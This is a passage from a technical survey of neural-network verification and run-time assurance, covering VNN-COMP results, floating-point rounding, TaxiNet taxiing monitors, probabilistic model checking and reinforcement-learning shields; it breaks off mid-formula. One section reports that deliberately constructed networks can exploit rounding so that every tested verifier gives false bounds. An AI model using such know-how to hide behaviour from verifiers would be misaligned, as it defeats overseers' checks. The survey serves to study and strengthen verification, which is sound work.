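Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools and 25 benchmarks, each a set of networks and properties with time limits. A correct "proved" or "violated" earns 10 points, a wrong verdict loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. On the 16 benchmarks of the main track, α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4.

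The competition applies the first four ACAS Xu properties to all 45 networks and each of the other six to a single network, for 186 instances in total. Three tools (nnenum, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN) settled every instance within the 116-second limit, proving 139 and finding violations in 47. In the original work, some of these took days and others never finished. Some of the 47 violations may not be faults in the networks, because the competition applies the third property to all 45 networks, while Katz and colleagues tested it on only 42.

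| 2025 benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 185 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 129 | 86 |
| Vision transformers (images) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 83 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. The largest network, VGGNet16, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN settled every instance. Some of those instances allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves little to search. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16 and use the architecture behind today's language models, but more than a third of their instances were not settled by any tool. That share overstates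 the difficulty of a typical image, because the benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases.

The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Another entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that first searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. So a simple search finds most of the violations that any tool finds, and the more elaborate methods help mainly with proofs.

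Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The organisers counted none of its main-track verdicts as wrong, which is encouraging but far from showing that the tool is sound. They usually do not know the right answer, so they mark a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

Verifiers sometimes report false proofs. In 2025 one benchmark consisted of 50 instances, each with a counterexample hidden by the designers, so "proved" was always the wrong verdict. CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT 12. The scoring also tolerates some guessing, because a verdict has a positive expected score once the probability that it is correct reaches 94%, which is too low for certifying an aircraft component. The organisers' long-term aim is to require each tool to output its proof in a form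 that a separate program can check. Users would then no longer have to trust the verifier itself.

### A steady answer can still be wrong

Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness. For a given picture *x* and a small distance ε, the property is:

for every x′ within ε of x, the network gives x′ the same label as x

In the vision-transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, so each colour value in the picture may change by one step out of 255. Another benchmark allows a camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

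As with the altitude network, a robust answer can still be wrong. The two vision transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Training for robustness can also make a network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list networks for small colour pictures that were trained to be provably robust. One trained for ε = 2/255 labels 84% of test pictures correctly, and 66% are both labelled correctly and certified robust. A network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255 labels only 57% correctly, and 35% are both correct and certified.

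We would like to prove that an image-recognition network reports a pedestrian whenever there is one in the picture, but its inputs are pixel values, and nobody has an accepted formula for "there is a pedestrian in the picture" in terms of pixels. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write "straight ahead and coming closer" as a range for each of the five inputs.

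Researchers therefore use regions that stand in for the real condition. One benchmark puts a second neural network in front of the first to generate runway pictures from an aircraft's position and heading, so the property can refer to those quantities directly. A proof about the combined network covers every picture the generator can produce, but those pictures may not include what a real camera records in the rain.

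Another benchmark checks sentence classifiers, including one meant to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted every version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing the results. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the right label throughout the box in 433 of 1,080 cases and found mislabelled points in the other 647. But many points in a box may correspond to no sentence, so a mislabelled point may be harmless. A new wording can also easily fall outside the box.

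K-safety properties are a partial reply to the lack of a formula. Instead of comparing one output with the truth, they compare the outputs of *k* runs with one another. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider set out the general theory in *Hyperproperties* (2010). Monotonicity is an example with *k* = 2:

for all x and x′, if x ≤ x′ then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

A network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part, for instance, should not raise its estimate when the sensors show more wear. Local robustness also compares two inputs, but it fixes one in advance, so the verifier varies only the other. To check a two-run property in which both inputs vary, the verifier can treat two copies of the network as one larger network with twice as many neurons.

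The competition's original format for writing properties could not express properties that involve several runs of one network or relate different networks. The version its organisers introduced in 2026 can, and the new benchmarks include 50 monotonicity instances for ACAS Xu. Symmetry would be another natural property to verify. If we reflect an encounter left to right, the network's advice should change from "weak left" to "weak right".

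K-safety properties catch contradictions without anyone having to specify the right answer, but a useless network can easily satisfy them. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would pass the symmetry test, because that advisory is its own mirror image. A network that always gave the same estimate of remaining life would satisfy the requirement that the estimate never rise. K-safety properties work best as additions to properties like Katz and colleagues', which rule out particular advice in particular situations.

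### Exact proofs and inexact arithmetic

All these proofs apply to the network as a function on real numbers. A computer uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits, so the network that runs in the aircraft is a slightly different function.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give a short example in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Double precision, the usual 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits, so between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴ it can represent only even integers. If a computer that rounds down adds from left to right,

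2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

because 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation and becomes 2⁵³. In a different order, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A neuron may add up thousands of terms, and parallel hardware can add them in a different order from one machine to the next, or even from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the mathematical network but unsound for the deployed one. Many verifiers allow for rounding only in their own calculations, so that their bounds contain the exact result. Every verifier the team tested gave incorrect bounds for the behaviour of some deployed networks. The team had built those networks deliberately, so the result shows what someone who controls a network could hide from a verifier. It is not evidence that ordinary networks often fail in this way.

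Rounding also affected VNN-COMP in 2025, where nobody was trying to deceive anyone. The organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored everything twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The choice mattered a good deal. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark NNV claimed 190 proofs out of 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 29 violations, so the two tools contradicted each other at least 19 times. With no tolerance NNV came first on that benchmark, and with the tolerance its score was zero. (NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which may explain the claims.)

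The 2026 rules are a compromise. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the stated region. If its output violates the property only within a small tolerance, the tool that found the counterexample still earns full points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample against another tool's proof.

Murray (2026) offers a more thorough answer in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The method starts from the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the next one. It also needs a Lipschitz constant *L*, a bound on how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. An input is robust at distance ε if

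margin > L × ε

With a margin of 4, *L* = 10 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 3, so the label cannot change. This check takes milliseconds, and researchers have recently applied it to networks with billions of parameters. But it assumes exact arithmetic. In the deployed network, rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so that network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray therefore keeps *L* for the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding could move the outputs for any input within ε of the original. The margin has to cover that amount as well.

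A company that trains its own network has much less practical need for this than one that downloads a network from a stranger. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray searched for test pictures with a false certificate at the usual values of ε and found none. False certificates existed only at distances of about two millionths or less. When an adversary could choose the network's parameters, ordinary test pictures received false certificates too, up to 7.9% of those certified for one of the classifiers.

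In Murray's tests, accounting soundly for rounding error loses few certificates on most networks. It loses more on one image classifier, but extra high-precision measurements before deployment recover most of them. The guarantee covers only plain layered networks with activation functions such as ReLU that add no rounding error, and it assumes that the hardware follows the standard rounding rules. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is ordinary Python without a machine-checked proof.

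### Where a proof can replace a handler

For the 42 networks that passed the head-on test, nobody has to write code to handle "clear of conflict" scoring best when an intruder is straight ahead at 1,600 feet. The verifier proved before takeoff that, rounding aside, this cannot happen. This is the strongest form of error handling because it needs no signal and no response. But the proof covers only the specified region. Outside it, the network may advise anything, and the proof provides no way to detect that the aircraft has left the region.

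Engineers can supply that warning themselves when the inputs are physical quantities. The program has all five numbers, so it can test whether the current encounter lies in a region with a proof. If not, it can raise an ordinary exception, and a run-time backup then has to take over. When the network violates a property, engineers can retrain it, or they can divide the region into boxes and use the same test to keep the boxes with proofs and send the rest to the backup. None of the ten properties specifies what the backup should do.

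The region test is nearly useless for a camera, because a new picture will almost never lie within 1/255 of one that the engineers checked beforehand. A check as fast as Murray's could instead run on each picture as it arrives. A failed check would mean that a tiny change to the picture might alter the answer, which is a reason for caution. A wrong answer with a large margin would still pass the check.

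The proof also assumes the inputs are correct. If the sensors put the intruder at 3,000 feet when it is at 1,700, the network receives an input outside the region the proof covers, and the guarantee for 1,700 feet does not apply. Each property also concerns a single advisory, whereas an encounter is a long sequence of advisories, turns and new measurements. Showing that the two aircraft never collide requires a proof about the whole loop.

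Such proofs exist for simpler systems. One VNN-COMP benchmark combines a controller, a model of how the system moves and a learned description of the safe states into one network. The verifier has to show that every state in the safe set meets the safety limits and leads only to other states in the set, so all of them are recoverable. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 instances and found violations in the other six. These systems have two to six state variables, and each proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model of motion is accurate.

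## A monitor that stops the aircraft: the TaxiNet taxiing system

TaxiNet is a research neural network from Boeing that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway. It uses a picture from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline. A controller uses these two estimates to steer.

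Engineers can mark out a safe region of inputs for ACAS Xu but not for TaxiNet, because nobody can list the pictures on which TaxiNet is right. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, instead built a system that checks the aircraft's position by other methods and slows or stops the aircraft when it might leave the runway.

### Verifying the switch instead of the network

The Collins design follows a pattern called Simplex, which *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) explains using TaxiNet as its example. An advanced controller, here the one that relies on the network, runs in normal conditions. A decision module switches between it and a safe controller, which performs less well but has been verified. If the module always switches in time and the safe controller works, the system stays safe however badly the advanced controller behaves. The general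 name for this approach is run-time assurance.

Aviation has a standard for this approach, ASTM F3269-17, which describes how to bound the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions", such as neural networks. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains why the usual certification method fails for neural networks. DO-178C requires developers to show that software does what its requirements state and nothing else. They write tests from the requirements and then look for code that the tests never ran, because such code may do something nobody intended. A neural network's code can't be traced back to requirements, and looking for untested code doesn't help because nearly all of the code runs on every image, whatever the network has learned.

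Cofer describes the goal as a standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration would accept as sufficient. A company could then keep improving the network without having the whole aircraft certified again.

### Three estimates and three commands

A monitor can examine a network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs or the state of the whole vehicle. Collins relied mainly on the state of the vehicle. An error is then a position from which the aircraft might leave the runway, which the system can test for without knowing whether TaxiNet's latest estimate was right.

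Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity readings from the GPS receiver. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. The system uses it when GPS is missing or less accurate, and also to correct the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate. It takes over when the other two are unavailable.

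The corrections matter because small errors accumulate. For example, a constant error of 0.05 m/s in the GPS velocity would put the position off by 3 m after a minute. For the inertial monitor, a constant error *b* in the acceleration gives a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* were 0.01 m/s², the position error would be half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute.

A selector forwards the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then issues one of three commands. NORMAL leaves the network's controller in charge, SLOW reduces the speed, and HALT stops the aircraft. A fourth monitor compares the camera image with TaxiNet's training data, and the system uses the result when deciding whether to resume after a SLOW or HALT.

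### What Collins proved and what it demonstrated

Collins used a tool called AGREE to check assume-guarantee contracts between the parts of the system. Such a contract states what a part may assume about its inputs and what it must then guarantee about its outputs. A simplified set for taxiing might look like this:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Position monitor | its sensor is as accurate as specified | the true position lies within the error bound it reports |
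| Selector | the monitors' error bounds are valid | the estimate it passes on has a valid bound |
| Contingency manager | the estimate has a valid bound | HALT comes while the aircraft can still stop on the runway |
| Brakes | the surface gives the specified grip | the aircraft stops within a known distance of a HALT |

The tool checks that the guarantees of some parts satisfy the assumptions of others, and that all the guarantees together imply that the aircraft stays on the runway. TaxiNet doesn't appear in the table because the argument needs no guarantee from it. Some assumptions, such as the accuracy of the sensors and the grip of the surface, don't follow from any part's guarantee, so engineers have to support them with tests.

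Collins also wrote formal specifications for the selector and the contingency manager and generated both components from them, with a proof that the components meet their specifications. The proof covers the logic for making selections and issuing commands, but it does not show that the vision monitor has found the right line, so the system could still act on a monitor output that is wrong but has high confidence.

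The evidence for the complete system is a demonstration. Collins deliberately trained one version of the network only on morning pictures and tested it at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon pictures and tested it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This makes it believable that the parts work together, but Cofer gives no failure rate, and a badly trained network is a fairly easy test for a monitor because its mistakes are large.

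### Stopping while there is still room

A monitor that waits until the aircraft reaches the edge is too late. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 10 m/s, pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline. The brakes take effect half a second after a HALT and slow the aircraft by 2 m/s every second. The stopping distance is

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 2) = 30 m

and in that distance the aircraft moves 30 × sin 10° = 5.2 m sideways. If the edge is 8 m from the centreline, HALT must come before the aircraft is 2.8 m out. Further out than that, the state is no longer recoverable by braking alone. If the position estimate may be wrong by 1 m, the limit shrinks to 1.8 m.

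This is why the design includes SLOW. At 5 m/s the same aircraft stops in 8.75 m and moves only 1.5 m sideways, so HALT isn't needed until the aircraft is nearly 6.5 m out. In the meantime, the network may recover and the monitors' uncertainty may fall. The contingency manager uses both the aircraft's current position and its predicted stopping point, so it can act while the aircraft is still well inside the edge.

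The inertial monitor can't delay a stop for long. With the acceleration error assumed above, its uncertainty reaches 2.8 m after about 24 seconds. From then on, an aircraft travelling at 10 m/s with that heading would have to stop even if it were exactly on the centreline.

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) calculated which states are dangerous if TaxiNet keeps steering. They divided position and heading into a grid of about a million states, rendered the camera's view at each one in a flight simulator, and recorded how the controller would steer. They then worked backwards from the runway's edge to find every state from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway, and repeated the calculation with an ideal network that always outputs the true position.

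The real network had a larger set of dangerous states, and the difference was greatest near the runway's edges. An aircraft close to the edge and facing outwards most urgently needs to correct its course, but little of the runway is in view, so TaxiNet's estimates are least reliable there. Braking might still save an aircraft in one of these states, so a designer needs a separate boundary for each response.

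### Putting the network's mistakes into a model

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) worked out how often TaxiNet would take the aircraft off the taxiway in the first place. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often each kind of mistake occurs, so they didn't have to analyse the network's 24 layers.

They divided the distance from the centreline into five zones and the heading into "left", "straight" and "right". Boeing supplied 11,108 pictures with known positions. In 7,035 of them the aircraft was pointing straight along the line. TaxiNet's estimate for these was "straight" in 4,748 cases (67.5%), "left" in 2,139 (30.4%) and "right" in 148 (2.1%). The table contains similar counts for every zone and heading.

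The table then goes into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. Each move has three steps:

1. The model draws a distance and a heading estimate at random, with the probabilities that the table gives for the aircraft's true state.
2. The controller uses the estimates to choose between going straight, turning left and turning right.
3. The aircraft moves to its next zone and heading.

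A probabilistic model checker is a program that adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to a chosen outcome. In probabilistic temporal logic, the question "What is the probability that the aircraft is eventually more than 8 m from the centreline?" is written P=? [F off-taxiway].

For example, one path in the sum starts with the aircraft on the centreline, pointing straight. With probability 0.266, mistaken estimates make the controller turn right, which puts the aircraft one zone to the right and pointing right. With probability 0.199, the controller then goes straight instead of turning back, and the aircraft reaches the outermost zone. With probability 0.172, the controller goes straight again and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The path's probability is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.9%. The matching path on the left is more than a hundred times less likely, because TaxiNet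 recognises a left heading 96% of the time and a right heading only 52%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard that checks each picture before the controller uses the result. They extracted patterns of activity inside the network that went with errors of more than 1 m or 5 degrees, using a separate set of 5,554 pictures. The guard rejects any picture that produces one of the selected patterns, and the system takes another picture. The system aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 17.9% of the 11,108 pictures.

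The first two rows of the table below are their measurements. Their paper shows the chances of leaving the taxiway or turning too far as graphs, so the next three rows were calculated by hand from their published model.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct zone | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 3 moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 29 moves | about 21% | about 14% |
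| Turns more than 35° within 29 moves | about 25% | about 13% |
| Aborts | never | about 1 in a million |

The guard helps, but Păsăreanu and colleagues also treat the tiny chance of an abort as evidence that the fail-safe is effective, which seems too generous. In the guarded model, the aircraft leaves the taxiway in about one run in seven, and the abort almost never prevents it. An abort requires ten rejections in a row, which is very unlikely when the guard passes more than four pictures in five.

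These percentages are useful for comparing designs, but they aren't forecasts for a real aircraft, because the model moves the aircraft a whole zone at a time and treats errors in distance and heading as independent. The model checker needs less than a tenth of a second for the long runs. The frequencies are uncertain because they come from a finite set of pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for this, but within a two-hour limit they could do so only for three moves. They also assume that the pictures are representative and that conditions stay the same. Distribution shift, a difference between the data used for the estimates and the data encountered in use, would invalidate the table.

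### When errors persist

The model also draws the error on each frame independently, as if a mistake on one frame made a mistake on the next no more likely. This assumption matters a great deal for any guard.

Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second and the network is wrong on 10% of them. A guard flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, and three flags in a row abort the run. If the frames are independent, they divide as follows:

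| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 8% | 2% |
| Right output | 4.5% | 85.5% |

The guard reduces the share of wrong outputs among those reaching the controller from 10% to 2.3%. It flags 12.5% of all frames, and more than a third of those flags are false alarms. The probability that three particular frames in a row are all flagged is 0.125³, or 1 in 512. On average, the system aborts after 584 frames, just under a minute. Even with a perfect network, false alarms would cause an abort about every 14 minutes.

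The unflagged errors do little harm in this version because they are usually isolated, and the controller can correct its steering a tenth of a second later. The probability of three in a row is 0.02³, or 1 in 125,000.

Now suppose the errors come in patches of 30 frames, perhaps because a long skid mark covers the centreline. The network is still wrong on 10% of frames, so there is one patch every 30 seconds on average. Suppose also that the guard flags every frame in 80% of patches and none in the rest. The system aborts within 0.3 seconds in the flagged patches. In the other 20%, the aircraft steers by wrong estimates for three seconds without warning, travelling 15 m at 5 m/s. If errors and flags were independent from frame to frame, 30 unflagged errors in a row would practically never happen.

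Both versions have the same error rate and the same guard accuracy per frame, so they produce the same table of frequencies. Taking another picture helps much less when errors persist, because the new picture shows the same skid mark. On a real taxiway, ten rejections in a row may be far more common than one in a million, and long stretches of undetected error may be too.

Torfah and colleagues saw this happen with a TaxiNet network in a flight simulator. They trained a monitor on 500 simulated runs to predict when the aircraft would stray from the centreline. The first version used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It mostly raised alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow interfered with the network. But the aircraft still left the runway near the markers at 1,000 feet, where skid marks covered the line. The researchers then gave the monitor information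 about skid marks over ten time steps. This version handed control to a stand-in for a human pilot after a sustained stretch of marks, and returned it to TaxiNet once the aircraft was clear of them.

Their monitor also had to give its warning early, so they trained it to predict the aircraft's behaviour five time steps ahead. They accepted more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed dangers, but they advise against trying to eliminate misses, because people stop paying attention to a monitor that constantly sounds alarms.

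### Is there a simpler monitor and a safe fallback?

Run-time assurance is useful only if the monitor and the fallback are easier to verify than the network, and Cofer notes that they might not be. For taxiing, they mostly are, because a monitor can be much less precise than the network. Steering smoothly along a line requires frequent estimates that are accurate to well under a metre. An estimate that is off by 2 m is often accurate enough to establish that an aircraft is not about to leave the runway.

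The advantage shrinks when GPS is unavailable. The vision monitor uses conventional image processing, which engineers can inspect, but like TaxiNet it has to find a painted line. Glare or skid marks could mislead both at once, so the two are less independent than their different designs would imply. For a network that detects pedestrians, a simpler monitor may not exist, because checking whether the network has missed someone requires another way to detect people.

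Stopping is a good fallback for taxiing, but an aircraft stopped on a runway blocks it and is in danger if another is about to land. Collins therefore made minimizing unnecessary stops on the runway a requirement. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and late in take-off it can no longer stop before the end of the runway, at which point continuing is usually safer.

Collins took on that harder case next, with a collision-avoidance network. In Cofer's plan, the network proposes a manoeuvre as five waypoints, based on the position, heading and speed of both aircraft. A run-time monitor oversees the system, and a contingency manager can switch to a conventional avoidance function. The goal is to keep a required separation between the aircraft, given assumptions about how other traffic behaves. The fallback is also a collision-avoidance system, and engineers must show that it works from every state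 where the monitor might trigger it.

Cofer (2023) reports a check of Boeing's collision-avoidance network with Marabou, a neural-network verifier. When the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart, the network always turned away, as intended. When an intruder approached at the minimum distance, however, the network did not turn away. A monitor could detect that situation from the two aircraft's positions, but by then there may be too little time left for the fallback, so the monitor would have to switch to it earlier.

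The calculation can also run in the opposite direction, from the safety of the whole aircraft to a specification for the network that would ensure it. *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, 2024) describes how to derive this specification and use it to monitor the network's outputs. As with the altitude network, the monitor can check a condition on the aircraft's true position only if another sensor supplies that position.

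### Generating monitors from written rules

Collins designed its monitors for one task. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, propose a general method called FAME. Safety engineers write rules in signal temporal logic, which can refer to measured quantities such as distance and confidence as well as to events. A program then turns each rule into a monitor. A violation can trigger a stop, a switch to a backup or a reduction in speed.

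They tested the monitor on a simulated car with a network that detects pedestrians. The rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed silently in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In one of these, glare made the network lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that a tracked pedestrian had vanished. The monitor needed less than 0.1% as much computing time as the network.

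The detection rate of 93.5% is less impressive than it looks because Yang and Wang counted a failure when the network's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks, so most of the agreement follows from the definition. The rate would be more informative if they had defined failure independently, for example as a collision or a pedestrian whom the car never detected. The sample is also small, and 29 out of 31 is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 99%.

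The two misses are more revealing. In both, the network mistook the pedestrian for something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule covered only objects already classified as pedestrians, so it did not apply. Yang and Wang propose adding this rule:

G(is_ped_truth → ¬is_statue_AI)

The rule means that the network must not label a pedestrian a statue. This is a good test in a simulator, where the true label is available. A moving car has no true label to compare with, so it can't use the rule as a monitor. The car would need a rule based on other evidence, such as a "statue" that changes position.

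The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Yang and Wang calculate that zero false alarms in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%, or one needless intervention in every 28 ordinary runs. The experiment measured only detection, not whether the car could stop or switch to a backup in time. Yang and Wang acknowledge that a monitor is only as good as its specification and that they tested one kind of rule on one kind of network in simulation.

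### Monitoring in live use

Companies already monitor many machine-learning systems in everyday operation, usually to detect a gradual loss of quality rather than an aircraft near the edge of a runway. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources on this practice, 37 academic and 57 from practitioners, vendors and other non-academic authors. Of the 78 that present an approach or a tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report only offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. The evidence is especially weak for generative AI, where it consists largely of non-academic sources and vendors' claims.

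Most sources focus on the model's predictions, and none covers the whole system from incoming data to the effect on users. A monitor may therefore show that quality has fallen without helping anyone find the cause.

Naveed and colleagues also found that tools have largely automated observing a system and detecting and reporting problems, while people still do much of the work of configuring monitors, investigating alerts and responding. This arrangement can be enough for a sales forecast, which someone can correct the next morning. But the taxiing aircraft in the earlier example, heading outwards from the centreline at 10 m/s, must receive a HALT within 1.6 seconds.

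## Blocking a learned controller's unsafe actions: shields

The TaxiNet monitors stop the aircraft once its position has become dangerous. A shield acts earlier, checking each action that a learned controller proposes and replacing any that could make an accident unavoidable. Unlike a Simplex system, which hands control to a different controller, a shield leaves the learned controller in charge of all other actions.

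Engineers compute a shield from a specification in temporal logic and a model of how the environment can respond. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Such a controller normally has to make mistakes to learn, so a shield is useful during training as well as afterwards.

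### A water tank as a game

Their running example is a hot-water tank whose controller learns to save energy by opening and closing an inlet valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. A smaller tank is enough to show the calculation. Its level must stay between 1 and 10, an open valve adds 2 at each step, a closed valve removes 1, and every switch binds for three steps. With X for "at the next step", the specification is

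G(1 ≤ level ≤ 10)
G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

and a third line like the second for closing.

A simple safeguard would check that the next level is within the limits. At level 8 it would allow the controller to open the valve, because the next level is 10. But the valve must then stay open for two more steps, which would take the level to 12 and then 14. The check first detects a problem at level 10, when the only way to avoid an overflow is to break the rule about switching.

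To look further ahead, engineers treat the problem as a safety game between the shield and an imaginary opponent. The opponent chooses what the environment does, within the limits of the model, and the shield chooses the action. The opponent wins if the system ever violates the specification. A program solves the game by working backwards from the violations:

1. It lists every state in which the level is between 1 and 10. A state consists of the level, the valve's position and the number of steps (0, 1 or 2) for which the valve still cannot move, so there are 60 states.
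2. It removes the states from which the next step must violate the limits. These are the states with the valve locked open at level 9 or 10, or locked closed at level 1. There are six.
3. It removes the states from which the next step must lead to a removed state. There are three: locked open for two more steps at level 7 or 8, and locked closed for two more steps at level 2.
4. It repeats this until a pass removes nothing, which happens on the third pass.

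The 51 states that remain are called the winning region. They are the tank's recoverable states. The shield allows an action only if the system stays in this region whatever the opponent does next. Opening at level 5 leads to level 7 with two locked steps to go, which the program has removed. Opening at level 4 leads to 6, 8 and 10, after which the valve can close. When the valve is free to move, the shield allows the following:

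| Level | Valve now closed | Valve now open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | must open | must stay open |
| 2 to 3 | either | must stay open |
| 4 | either | either |
| 5 to 8 | must stay closed | either |
| 9 to 10 | must stay closed | must close |

The controller can therefore open the valve only at 4 or below and close it only at 4 or above. Every state in the region has at least one action that keeps the system in the region, so the shield can always allow an action, and the tank stays within its limits indefinitely.

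The opponent has no choice in this small tank because the flows are fixed. In the original tank, the inflow through an open valve varies between 1 and 2 litres per second, and the outflow between 0 and 1. Each second, the opponent can pick the worst case, either 2 litres in or 1 litre out. The tank holds 100 litres, and its shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because the level could rise by 6 litres before the valve can close.

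### What happens when the model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues place a shield either before the controller, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the controller, where it checks the chosen action and replaces it if necessary. The second arrangement works even with a trained controller that can't be retrained. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds of shield enforce the specification and block an action only when it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

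The experiments tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine video game and a water tank. Computing each shield took about two seconds or less for the robots, the car and the tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded controllers performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and often learned faster. But the shields for the car and the submarine read the state directly from the simulator, so these experiments did not test what happens when perception is wrong.

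The guarantee also depends on the model of the environment. Suppose the small tank's valve actually adds 3 per step. The shield allows the controller to open it at level 4, and after three steps the level is 13. The proof doesn't cover this, because the construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the shield. Without this rule, an opponent could ignore the model's limits and always win. But in the water-tank game, all such behaviour leads to a single state in which the shield has already won, so the shield allows every action from then on.

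Entering that state signals that the model is wrong. Engineers could raise an exception when the level jumps from 4 to 7 and have a fallback close the valve early. That would break the three-step rule, but wear on a valve is less serious than a flood. The specification does not rank the two requirements, so engineers would have to add the fallback separately. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method and argue that it is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

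### Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning

A controller that works from camera images needs a way to convert them into the quantities that the shield's rules use. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) uses an object detector for this. In its method, Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), the controller learns from the whole image, while a separate guard uses only the detected positions of objects that matter for safety.

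They write the guard's rules in differential dynamic logic, which can describe a computer that makes decisions at separate moments and a physical system that moves continuously between them. The statement to prove has the form

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

Here init describes the starting states, ctrl the choices open to the controller, and plant the equations of motion. The star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that if the system starts in an allowed state, it stays safe no matter how many times the controller makes an allowed choice and the system then moves according to the equations. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof before training begins, and a program derives the guard from the proved formula.

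One of their examples is a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle in a straight line. In a slightly rearranged form, its rule allows an acceleration *a* only if

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2B < d − ε

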